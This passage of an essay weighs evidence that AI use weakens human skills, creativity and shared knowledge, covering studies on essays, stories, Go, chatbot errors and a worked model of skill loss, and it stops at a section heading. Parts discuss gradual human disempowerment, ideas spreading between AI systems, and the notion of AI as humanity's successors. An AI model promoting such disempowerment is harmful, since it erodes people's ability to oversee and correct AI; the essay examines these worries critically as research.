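Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not reached the finals of two elite contests that forbid AI, those with stronger traces improved more slowly, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Finalists showed no clear difference. Among finalists who had started competing since AI coding tools appeared, those whose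 practice shifted most towards the AI pattern did somewhat better in one of the two contests, the university one, though that result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to practise better. His data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. For example, a programmer who sticks to easy problems would also solve more of them at the first attempt and improve slowly, even without using AI. The traces became more common with each group of newcomers, but the timing of the increase doesn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT. If the 18 points do measure the harm from AI, several years of AI have slowed these programmers' progress slightly. These programmers also practise voluntarily, and a pupil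 who never wanted to learn algebra has much less reason to resist an easy answer.

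## Effort, originality and variety in creative work

Premises 1 and 2 are about creative effort as well as attention and skill. Worries about AI and creativity often mix up three claims: that people put less effort into creative work, that individual works get worse, and that works become more alike. One of these can be true while another is false. A novelist who gets her plot from a chatbot may work less and still write a better book, and if thousands of novelists do the same, their books may be better but more alike.

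Suppose five pupils write stories for a class anthology, first alone and then with plot ideas from the same chatbot. A teacher rates each story out of 10. (The stories and ratings are invented.)

| Pupil | Plot, alone | Rating | Plot, with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A lighthouse keeper at war with gulls | 4 | A girl finds a magic compass | 7 |
| Ben | A stolen exam paper | 5 | A boy finds a magic map | 7 |
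| Chloe | A grandmother who used to box | 5 | A girl finds a magic key | 7 |
| Dev | A flood at a chess club | 6 | A boy finds a magic coin | 7 |
| Ella | Two sisters who share one coat | 8 | Two sisters who share one coat | 8 |

The average rating rises from 5.6 to 7.2. A reader will probably enjoy a randomly chosen story more, but anyone who reads the whole anthology will read the same story four times. No pupil has a reason to stop using the chatbot, because the teacher marks each story separately.

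### Essays with and without a chatbot

The best-known experiment on effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In three sessions over four months, 54 people from universities around Boston wrote 20-minute essays on SAT questions. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google with AI answers switched off, and the third had no tools. Everyone wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and the researchers used the recordings to estimate how strongly activity in different regions was connected.

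Connectivity was strongest overall in people without tools, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. The interviews after the first session also showed large differences:

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not quote their essay correctly | 15 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership of it | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed no ownership | 3 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

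The ChatGPT group's difficulty quoting their essays is weak evidence of damaged memory, because people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, and by the third session the group was mostly copying and pasting. The copying is good evidence that they put less effort into those essays. The ownership figures are more mixed than the usual summary suggests, since fewer people claimed full ownership of their essays with a search engine than with ChatGPT.

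The claim about lasting harm depends on an optional fourth session. Only 18 people came back, and they swapped conditions, so former ChatGPT users now wrote without tools. Their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in its first session, but lower than that group's peaks in its second and third. Lack of practice could explain this, because they were writing their first unaided essay of the study. Teachers still gave their essays high scores. Adam Green, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, points out that the former ChatGPT users were also rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may use different mental resources from starting a new one.

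In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise several statistical problems. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives, and they gave two opposite descriptions of one quoting result from the fourth session. The search group's results also count against the idea that more help from a tool means more "cognitive debt", since people who used Google could quote their essays just as well as people who used no tool.

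The brain data would be hard to interpret even without these problems. Kosmyna told Scientific American that high connectivity can mean deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain". So the study supports the claim that people put less effort into an essay when a chatbot can write it, but it provides little evidence about whether they become worse writers.

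### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the anthology pattern in an experiment. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some could get one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no AI. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

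Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable the story was. The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on a short creativity test beforehand. The most creative writers, whose stories were already good, gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to AI ideas made a story 0.7 to 0.9 points more similar to the others in its group. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the shift was about a tenth of that range. The AI-assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the chatbot's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed close to the ideas they started from.

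Later experiments mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found a small increase in sameness that publication bias did not explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted work is closer to the rest of its group than about 63% of unaided works are to theirs. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it also appeared in comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread, though few studies looked at such work.

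Everyone in Doshi and Hauser's experiment drew on the same model, but giving writers a choice of chatbots probably wouldn't make their work much more varied. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Liwei Jiang and colleagues call this similarity the "Artificial Hivemind". According to The Decoder, they found that models from different companies sometimes produced identical phrases.

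Variety also depends on which part of the work people hand over to AI. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers who received AI ideas produced the least varied collection. The collection kept its variety when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording. Polishing may still make writing styles more alike. Nature Asia (2026) summarises research by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues showing that AI writing assistants weaken some of the features of language that distinguish one person from another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) adds that these assistants can push culturally distinct writing towards the styles a model represents best.

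Some of this sameness may be fixable. Wenger and Kenett tried making chatbots choose words more randomly and got nonsense. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), a more targeted method, which steers a model away from its most common answers, raised the variety of meaning in the output by 85% to 167%. Of the 16 people who tried it, 11 said they would use its strongest setting for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for the ordinary versions. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that users don't necessarily prefer bland answers.

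### After the chatbot is gone

If people's ideas stay alike after they stop using AI, then AI has changed the people as well as their work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 61 Chinese students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first day. For the next five days, half used ChatGPT for tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object or inventing features for a product. Everyone worked without it again on day 7 and day 30.

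The ChatGPT group did much better while it had the tool, then fell back to about the level of the other students but not below it, so this is not evidence of deskilling. But its ideas were still more alike on day 30, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 for students who had never used ChatGPT. The groups had started at 0.35 and 0.36.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", which is too strong. The day-30 test was a single task about uses for a sponge, with about 30 students in each group, so a few students with similar answers could shift the average. One of the paper's tables shows former ChatGPT users ahead on novelty that day, although the text reports no difference. de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that sameness carries over to later tasks, but they had only a few studies to draw on. Looking at examples narrows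 people's ideas even without AI, so some carry-over is plausible, but nobody knows whether it would last for years.

### Questions that nobody posts

Creative work and problem-solving also draw on a shared stock of knowledge, and people may add less to it when they can ask a chatbot in private. The clearest example is Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions, others answer, and anyone with the same problem can later read the answer for free.

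Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. The votes that posts received changed little, so the decline was not limited to poor or repeated questions. By 2025, users were asking about as few new questions each month as when the site was new.

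ChatGPT was not the only cause, since questions had been declining for years and many users disliked the site's strict moderators. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) found no similar fall in programmers' forums on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. Fewer posts don't mean that programmers know less, since many now get an answer in seconds. But that answer stays in one person's chat, where other programmers can't find or correct it.

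Andrew Peterson (2025) uses a simple model to show how such choices could lead to what he calls "knowledge collapse". It works as follows:

1. Knowledge forms a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.
2. People can learn from the whole curve at full price, or from AI at a discount. AI covers only the middle.
3. Whatever people learn goes into a public pool.
4. If many people choose AI, the pool loses its tails, and the public ends up with a distorted picture of what there is to know.

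In the main version of his model, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth when AI is 20% cheaper than when there is no discount. People can prevent this if they quickly notice that rare ideas are valuable and pay to look for them. The result therefore depends on how slowly they notice, and on whether AI leaves out rare ideas. A chatbot that can find an obscure paper in Portuguese may give people access to more of these ideas than they had before.

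Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which someone who works on her own problem also learns something general, and a little of that reaches everyone else. AI that gives good advice on her particular problem removes her reason to do the work. If the advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut their effort in response, general knowledge can eventually disappear even though everyone is getting good advice. As with the anthology, each person's choice is reasonable but harms the group. But general knowledge in this model comes from people's own learning, so the argument weakens where AI discovers something that people can then learn.

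### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and strong Go programs soon became available to everyone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before AlphaGo.

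Professional Go players used superior AI to improve their play. This is strong evidence against the idea that a superior machine always makes people give up or stop inventing. It is also a counterexample to Robbins and Blundell (2025), who argue in *Losing Our Voice?* that generative AI will discourage human expression by setting too high a standard.

Still, players can make more new moves without their play becoming more varied. If AI shows every professional the same excellent opening, the first to use it makes a new move and the rest copy it. Go also has features that most creative work lacks. Players can't consult a program during a serious match, so they have to learn from it beforehand. They find out who won, and they benefit from surprising an opponent who has studied the same program. A copywriter can use AI at every stage, and her client may never compare her slogan with anyone else's.

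### Why harmful ideas have had limits

The argument about culture extends beyond creative work to beliefs and customs. Researchers who study cultural evolution treat a recipe, a song or a religious belief as something that people copy with small changes. Versions that people remember, enjoy or find useful get copied more, so they become common. Nobody has to plan this, and the result need not be good for anyone, as when a false rumour spreads better than a dull correction.

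However, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a harmful belief can spread only so far if it ruins the people who hold it. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that her people's ancestors would return and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The prophecy spread no further, and Kulveit compares it to a virus that kills its hosts before they can infect others.

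Kulveit worries that ideas could come to spread mainly between AI systems, and that nothing would then select against those that harm people. Similarly, a virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another, because its survival doesn't depend on the second. In a small example he gives of an idea passing through AI, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article as a source for the recipe.

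One reader replied that the Xhosa now number more than nine million, so the prophecy didn't destroy them. Another asked why ideas that no longer need people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent. Both objections have some force. The first also suggests a different reason the prophecy died out, that its survivors could see it had failed. People could still see such a failure if AI spread the next prophecy. Kulveit himself thinks mass self-destruction is less likely than ideas that persuade people to use their resources to spread those ideas through AI, such as the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors.

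Kulveit and his colleagues say AI could change culture by changing which ideas succeed, and by producing and testing new ones much faster than people can learn to resist them. AI output also becomes training data for later models, a cycle that Morteza Dehghani, one of Sourati's co-authors, told USC Dornsife "reinforces itself". Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had AI repeatedly turn text into images and images back into text without human intervention. The results drifted towards generic pictures. People normally choose which images to keep, so the experiment shows the drift they would have to counteract rather than what culture will become.

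### What would count against "memetic capture"

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) combines these worries into one concept. Sahoo defines memetic capture as AI gradually displacing the ways people produce, select, pass on and contest culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to what people want, and people can't recognise that this has happened. AI could do this by making creative works, choosing which ones people see, or replacing the friends, teachers and critics with whom people form their values.

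The last part of the definition makes capture hard to refute, as is true of any decline that is supposed to make itself hard to notice. But the other parts imply predictions, and Sahoo proposes measurements for some of them, such as the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans. If that share stayed high for years while AI could make most works cheaply, this would count against the claim that AI is displacing human creators.

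So far, people listen to little of the music that AI produces. In January 2026, the music service Deezer said it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 39% of all new uploads. A couple of months earlier, it had reported that such tracks made up only about 0.5% of listening and that most of those plays were fraudulent. The low figure is partly explained by Deezer's policy of labeling AI tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations, which shows that a company can still control what its software selects.

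Text is harder to assess. Jonáš Doležal and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. They found signs that the range of meanings online had narrowed, but no significant evidence that accuracy had fallen. Detectors make mistakes, and many new websites have almost no readers, so AI text could make up much less than 35% of what people read.

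Sahoo also proposes a diversity index:

$$\pi_d = \min\left(1, \frac{S_{AI}}{S_{base}}\right)$$

*S* measures how evenly works are spread across languages, styles and values, for AI-made culture and for human culture in the same place. The index divides the AI score by the human score, which creates a flaw he partly acknowledges. If human culture scores 4 and AI culture scores 2, the index is 0.5. If people then copy AI until their own score drops to 2, the index rises to a perfect 1, even though human culture has lost half its variety. Comparing new works with human works from before 2022 would avoid this.

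An experiment could test the claim that people can't recognise what they have lost. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to spend several months without AI companions or AI-selected feeds, then ask whether they wanted their old habits back. If most of them did, that would count against capture. If many were glad to be rid of those habits, that would suggest that people couldn't judge them while they had them, but could recover their judgement within months. People do still complain about low-quality AI content, and Merriam-Webster made "slop", a word for it, its word of the year for 2025.

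## How weaker skills could lock in dependence on AI

If using AI weakens a skill, people may notice that they are getting worse and practise more, which would correct the loss. But they might instead ask AI for more help and check its work less, which would leave them with even less practice. Premise 3 is that weak skills increase reliance in this way, and premise 4 is that nothing breaks this cycle in time.

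### How often people catch a chatbot's mistakes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. A person who hands over part of the work but still judges the result has not surrendered in this sense. Their three experiments gave a total of 1,372 participants questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

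In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

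| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Their confidence did not drop noticeably when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much judgement people gave up. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer, but some of those people would have made the same mistake alone, since people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes people who never consulted the chatbot and so understates the effect on those who did.

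It was also reasonable to trust the chatbot. Ordinary chatbots answer far more than half of questions like these correctly, and the participants had no reason to think this one was different. Based on the figures in the table, the chatbot would have raised people's average score if it had been right more than about 36% of the time and they had followed it just as readily. Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that surrender is not inherently bad and that the key issue is knowing when AI is doing the thinking.

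The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they had asked for, while the comparison group rejected 20%. So people failed to check partly because they made less effort, not because they were unable to. But even the participants with incentives and feedback followed most of the wrong advice, although the feedback had shown them that this chatbot made mistakes, a warning most users never get.

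Deadlines made things worse in the second experiment. When people who had 30 seconds per question consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only about 6% of the time. A translator paid by the page works under similar time pressure, though over hours rather than seconds.

### Whether weaker people rely on AI more

Shaw and Nave also gave everyone a two-minute reasoning test. Across the three experiments, people with lower scores were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, although the second experiment alone showed no such link. This supports the part of premise 3 about checking.

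There was less support for the claim that weaker reasoners rely on AI more. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice averaged 6.12 out of 13 on the reasoning test, and people who consulted it once or never averaged 6.16. In the first experiment, weaker reasoners appeared to use it more, but the result could have been due to chance. Trust in AI predicted use much better than reasoning ability did.

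If weak and strong reasoners consult AI equally often, the weak ones will make more mistakes but won't necessarily lose skill faster. They might still get less practice, because accepting an answer takes less thought than checking it. Nobody followed these participants long enough to find out. The reasoning test also measures a general ability, so it can't show whether someone who loses a particular skill then relies on AI more.

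Surveys about real work point toward premise 3 but are harder to interpret. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who had more confidence in themselves reported more.

That would fit the loop if losing a skill makes people less sure of themselves. But people can lose a skill without noticing, and they would then stay confident and check the AI's work badly. The survey also relied on people's own reports of their thinking. Someone who uses AI to reformat a table may report little critical thinking because the task doesn't need much.

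Michael Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more also offloaded more of their thinking and did worse on measures of critical thinking. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that he measured people only once, so his data can't show which came first. A loop in which AI use weakens skills and weaker skills increase AI use would produce this correlation, but so would differences in education that affected both AI use and test scores.

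To separate these possibilities, researchers need to follow people over time. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months:

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
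| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Say they can solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Say they can check answers to them | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

These are the changes a loop would produce, with AI use rising as people's confidence in their own ability falls. But the samples were very small. The fall from 90.0% to 72.7% is a change from 18 of 20 people in the first survey to 16 of 22 in the third. Some participants also left and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and ran no significance tests.

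The surveys also measured confidence rather than skill. Fewer than half of the people in the third survey solved the hardest of four test problems, so any who had become less confident may have been judging their ability accurately. Many still tried to think for themselves. The most common routine in that survey was to think about a problem first, then search the internet, and only then ask ChatGPT.

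The evidence so far supports the claim that people often fail to check AI output, and gives some support to the claim that people with weaker skills check it less well. There is little evidence on whether people hand over more work to AI as their skills decline.

### A worked example of the loop

A small model shows why that gap in the evidence matters. All of its numbers are invented. Let *s* be a translator's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and let *r* be the share of her tasks that she delegates to AI. In each period, perhaps a few months, her skill changes like this:

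$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.2\,(1-r)(1-s_t) - 0.05\,r\,s_t$$

The term with 0.2 is what she learns from the tasks she does herself, and it shrinks as she approaches mastery because she has less left to learn. The term with 0.05 is what she forgets because she delegates the rest. Her skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$s^* = \frac{0.2\,(1-r)}{0.2\,(1-r) + 0.05\,r}$$

If she delegates half of her tasks, her skill settles at 0.80. If she delegates 90% of them, it settles at about 0.31.

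Her starting skill doesn't appear in the second formula, so if she always delegates half, she ends up at 0.80 whether she began at 0.2 or 0.95. An earlier decline, such as one caused by her phone, would make her translate less well for some years but would make no lasting difference.

Now suppose that how much she delegates depends on her skill. Above 0.6 she delegates half of her tasks, but below 0.6 she finds the work so hard that she delegates 90%. Compare a translator who starts just above this line with one who starts just below it:

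| Periods passed | Starts at 0.65 | Starts at 0.55 | Starts at 0.55 but always delegates half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

An initial difference of 0.10 grows to almost 0.5. In the last column, a translator who starts at 0.55 but still does half of the work herself recovers completely. So an earlier decline matters in the long run only if people with weaker skills delegate more.

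Lock-in also requires weaker people to delegate enough more than stronger people to keep their skills low. If the translator delegated 70% of her tasks whenever her skill was below 0.6, her skill would rise toward 0.63, pass 0.6 on the way, and then climb to 0.80. She gets stuck below 0.6 only if she delegates more than about 73% of her tasks there. This suggests one use for a guided tutor that withholds answers, since it limits delegation by the learners who would otherwise delegate the most.

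The translator whose skill has sunk to 0.31 can still recover. If she does everything by hand for three periods, her skill reaches 0.65, and it then keeps rising even if she goes back to delegating half of her work. A skilled translator can also get stuck. If she starts at 0.80 and delegates everything for six periods, perhaps during a rush of work, her skill drops to 0.59 and keeps falling after the rush ends.

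Low skill also doesn't by itself make someone dependent on AI. The translator with a skill level of 0.31 is dependent in the strict sense only if she can't absorb what she would lose during those three periods of practice, or if nobody will let her work that slowly.

Everyone could end up at 0.31 without any loop. If AI becomes so good that even the best translators delegate 90% of their tasks, all translators will sink to the same level, wherever they started. Some people may find this more plausible than the threshold version because it needs only one assumption about behaviour, that people use a tool more when it improves. The dispute about what social media did beforehand would then be irrelevant to the long-run result.

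The model leaves out a lot. It treats all delegated work as equally useless for learning, although a translator can learn from an AI draft by studying it closely. It also assumes that people delegate more only because their skills are weaker. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust was a better predictor, and trust could rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to skill.

### Published models of decline and recovery

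Jolakoski and colleagues built a more elaborate model of the same problem, which tracks two human abilities over time. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised intelligence* is what a person has learned. In the model, reasoning helps people learn, and knowledge gives them something to reason with. AI can also strengthen or weaken either effect and change how fast each ability fades.

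The size of AI's effect depends on *R*, the ratio of AI's ability to people's:

$$H = \frac{R^4}{R^4 + 1}$$

*H* is the fraction of its maximum effect that AI has reached. Jolakoski and colleagues estimate *R* at 0.54 from benchmark scores, which puts *H* at 8%. If people's ability fell by a fifth and AI's did not change, *H* would rise to about 17%. Their equations therefore contain a loop much like the one in the translator example, but with a smooth curve instead of a sudden threshold. In their model, AI's ability partly depends on people's, which weakens the effect.

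This loop can help people as well as harm them. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, with each effect measured as a percentage change from normal. If the benefit is smaller than the harm, people end up reasoning less well and knowing less. If the benefit is more than 1.89 times the harm, they end up better at both, because the extra knowledge supports their reasoning. In between, they know more but reason less well. For example, a 50% harm and a 70% benefit lower reasoning by about 2 points and raise knowledge by about 3, on a scale like that of IQ.

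Jolakoski and colleagues also find settings in which ability has no stable level. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, and this effect grows past a certain strength, ability declines without levelling off, which would be the most severe kind of lock-in. But if AI changes only that contribution, its maximum effect must be at least 1.23 times the contribution's normal size for this to happen. At full strength, AI would then have to make better reasoners learn less than worse ones, which is hard to believe.

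Under another setting, reasoning and knowledge rise and fall together in a cycle of about 31 years, and reasoning scores range from 9 to 43 on a scale where 100 is the starting point. Jolakoski and colleagues present these results as possibilities, not forecasts. They chose the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it from data, and they know of no study that has followed people's abilities through several years of heavy AI use.

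In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, people take longer to recover from a setback as they approach the point where the stable level disappears. If pupils needed more weeks each autumn to get back to where they had been before the summer, that might be a warning. But the model ignores differences between people and random ups and downs, so the researchers don't think it is ready to be used as an alarm.

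Aouad and colleagues model a person's effort, so their work bears more directly on how less skilled people behave. In the simplest version of their model, workers who lose skill try harder, whereas the translator delegates more as she gets worse. Her behaviour is closer to their second version, in which skilled workers are better at judging unreliable AI, put in more effort and widen their lead over less skilled workers.

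Some evidence fits this second version. Aouad and colleagues cite one study in which more experienced workers judged an algorithm's output more accurately, and another in which stronger mathematics students gained more from AI because they put in more effort when using it. They also cite several studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. Those studies mostly measured what workers produced with AI, so they don't show whether the weaker workers kept practising.

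Aouad and colleagues also show that a firm could lose output in the long run even though AI helps every worker. Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 units a day, an unskilled one produces 5, and AI adds 1 unit to each. Before AI, 80% of the staff are skilled, so the average is 9. If people put in so little effort with AI that only half remain skilled, the average falls to 8.5. A manager who compared equally skilled workers with and without AI would still see a benefit from AI.

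In another version, an AI tool becomes more helpful when it works but fails just as often. Workers decide how much effort to make before they know whether it will fail. They make less effort when the tool is more helpful, so less of the work gets done when it fails. Aouad and colleagues prove that this loss can outweigh the gain from the tool's extra help. They recommend that firms and schools offer remedial training and make AI slightly harder to use, so that people keep making an effort.

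Both groups of researchers find decline under some assumptions and recovery under others. Neither measured how a person's use of AI changes as her skill changes. An experiment could train people to randomly assigned levels of skill at a new task, then give them all the same AI tool and record how much they delegate. The less trained people would probably catch up if they delegated only a little more than the others, but the loop between weaker skills and dependence on AI would be a real concern if they delegated nearly everything.

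### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that would restrain it. He is mainly criticising the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards disaster while its members watch without intervening.

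People have often fought back against new machines. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, and their demands included rules on AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, partly because the workers whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also cites psychological research on *reactance*, the urge to win back a freedom that feels threatened.

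Countries also differ. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers with the lighter approach of the United States and tight state control in China. A decline that took hold in one might not take hold in the others, and people could then see what they had lost by looking abroad. He adds that people may act before AI becomes very powerful because they expect it to, and he calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity".

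This is a good objection to any account that leaves out resistance, including Sahoo's equation. But it mostly concerns resistance over jobs, pay and control. The Luddites, for example, were defending their livelihoods. A programmer who can no longer find a bug without AI may like the tool that made her worse. She would feel reactance only if she felt that someone was taking away a freedom.

Resistance could still protect skills by accident. If writers protect their pay by winning a contract that limits AI, they also keep writing. Institutions have also sometimes responded to harms that didn't cause riots, as when schools restricted phones and aviation regulators made pilots practise flying by hand. In both cases, somebody with the power to act could see the harm. Teachers could see pupils looking at their phones, and investigators could reconstruct a crash.

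A defender of the argument about cultural decline can reply that weakened institutions may not respond. An agency whose staff have stopped checking AI is less likely to notice that they need training. Jedlička concedes that early choices about technology can become very hard to reverse, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns that although societies have usually corrected themselves before, they may not this time, because they have never faced machines more intelligent than people.

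If defenders of the reply assume that institutions are too weak to respond, they are assuming premise 4, which is what they need to show. They could test this premise by planting errors in the work of agencies that delegate different amounts to AI, then recording how long each takes to find the errors and change its procedures. To respond, an agency needs only a few people who can recognise a problem and enough authority to make the others act.

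Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation to AI, however extensive, amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence, such as the right to overrule the AI, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

The same standard applies to skills. If every translation agency in a country used AI for everything, but a few hundred people there still translated by hand and could teach others, the country could rebuild the profession. Rebuilding would be slow and expensive, and a country that needed a thousand court interpreters next month would struggle to find them. But the loss would become permanent only if the last teachers and the means of training new ones disappeared too. Most of the evidence concerns the population's average skill, which is a poor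 guide to whether that would happen.

### Checking work without the skill to do it

Premise 3 assumes that people need a skill to check the work. In some fields, they can now also leave the checking to a program and still have good reason to trust the result. For example, a *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument against a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

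In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a team that wrote out the whole proof in a form that a proof assistant could check, and in 2014 they completed the full check that no human reader had managed.

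AI systems can now write proofs in this form. A person who couldn't have found or followed such a proof can still rely on it, because the check doesn't depend on her skill or on how tired she is. The same method can prove that a piece of software will always behave as its specification requires. If more work took this form, people could lose the skill of producing it and still be able to catch errors, so cognitive surrender would do much less harm.

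However, a proof assistant checks only that the proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts its list of customers, and a proof that the result is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer would pass, because an empty list is in order. The company should also have required that the sorted list contain the same customers as the original. AI could suggest that requirement, but someone still has to judge whether the requirements match what the company wants.

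That judgement is a skill too, and people may learn it mainly by doing the work that AI now does for them. A programmer who has lost data to a careless sorting routine is more likely to think of the missing requirement. If new programmers never write such routines, they may not develop the judgement that the proofs depend on. Or they might learn it faster by writing many specifications and seeing how each one fails. We have too little experience with either kind of training to know.

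Most work can't take this form, because nobody can state precisely what a correct result is. A program can confirm that every figure in a Portuguese contract also appears in the English version, but it can't prove that a translated poem is still sad or that a polite refusal hasn't become rude. Somebody who knows both languages still has to read those translations.

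## Whether weaker skills make people easier to replace

Premise 3 is that people with weaker skills rely on AI more or lose their roles to it sooner. Employers usually decide whether to replace someone, and they compare the cost of the worker with the cost of AI. A worker whose skill declines costs more for the same amount of good work, so the employer will probably replace them sooner. How much sooner depends mainly on how fast AI is getting cheaper.

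### When AI becomes cheaper than a worker

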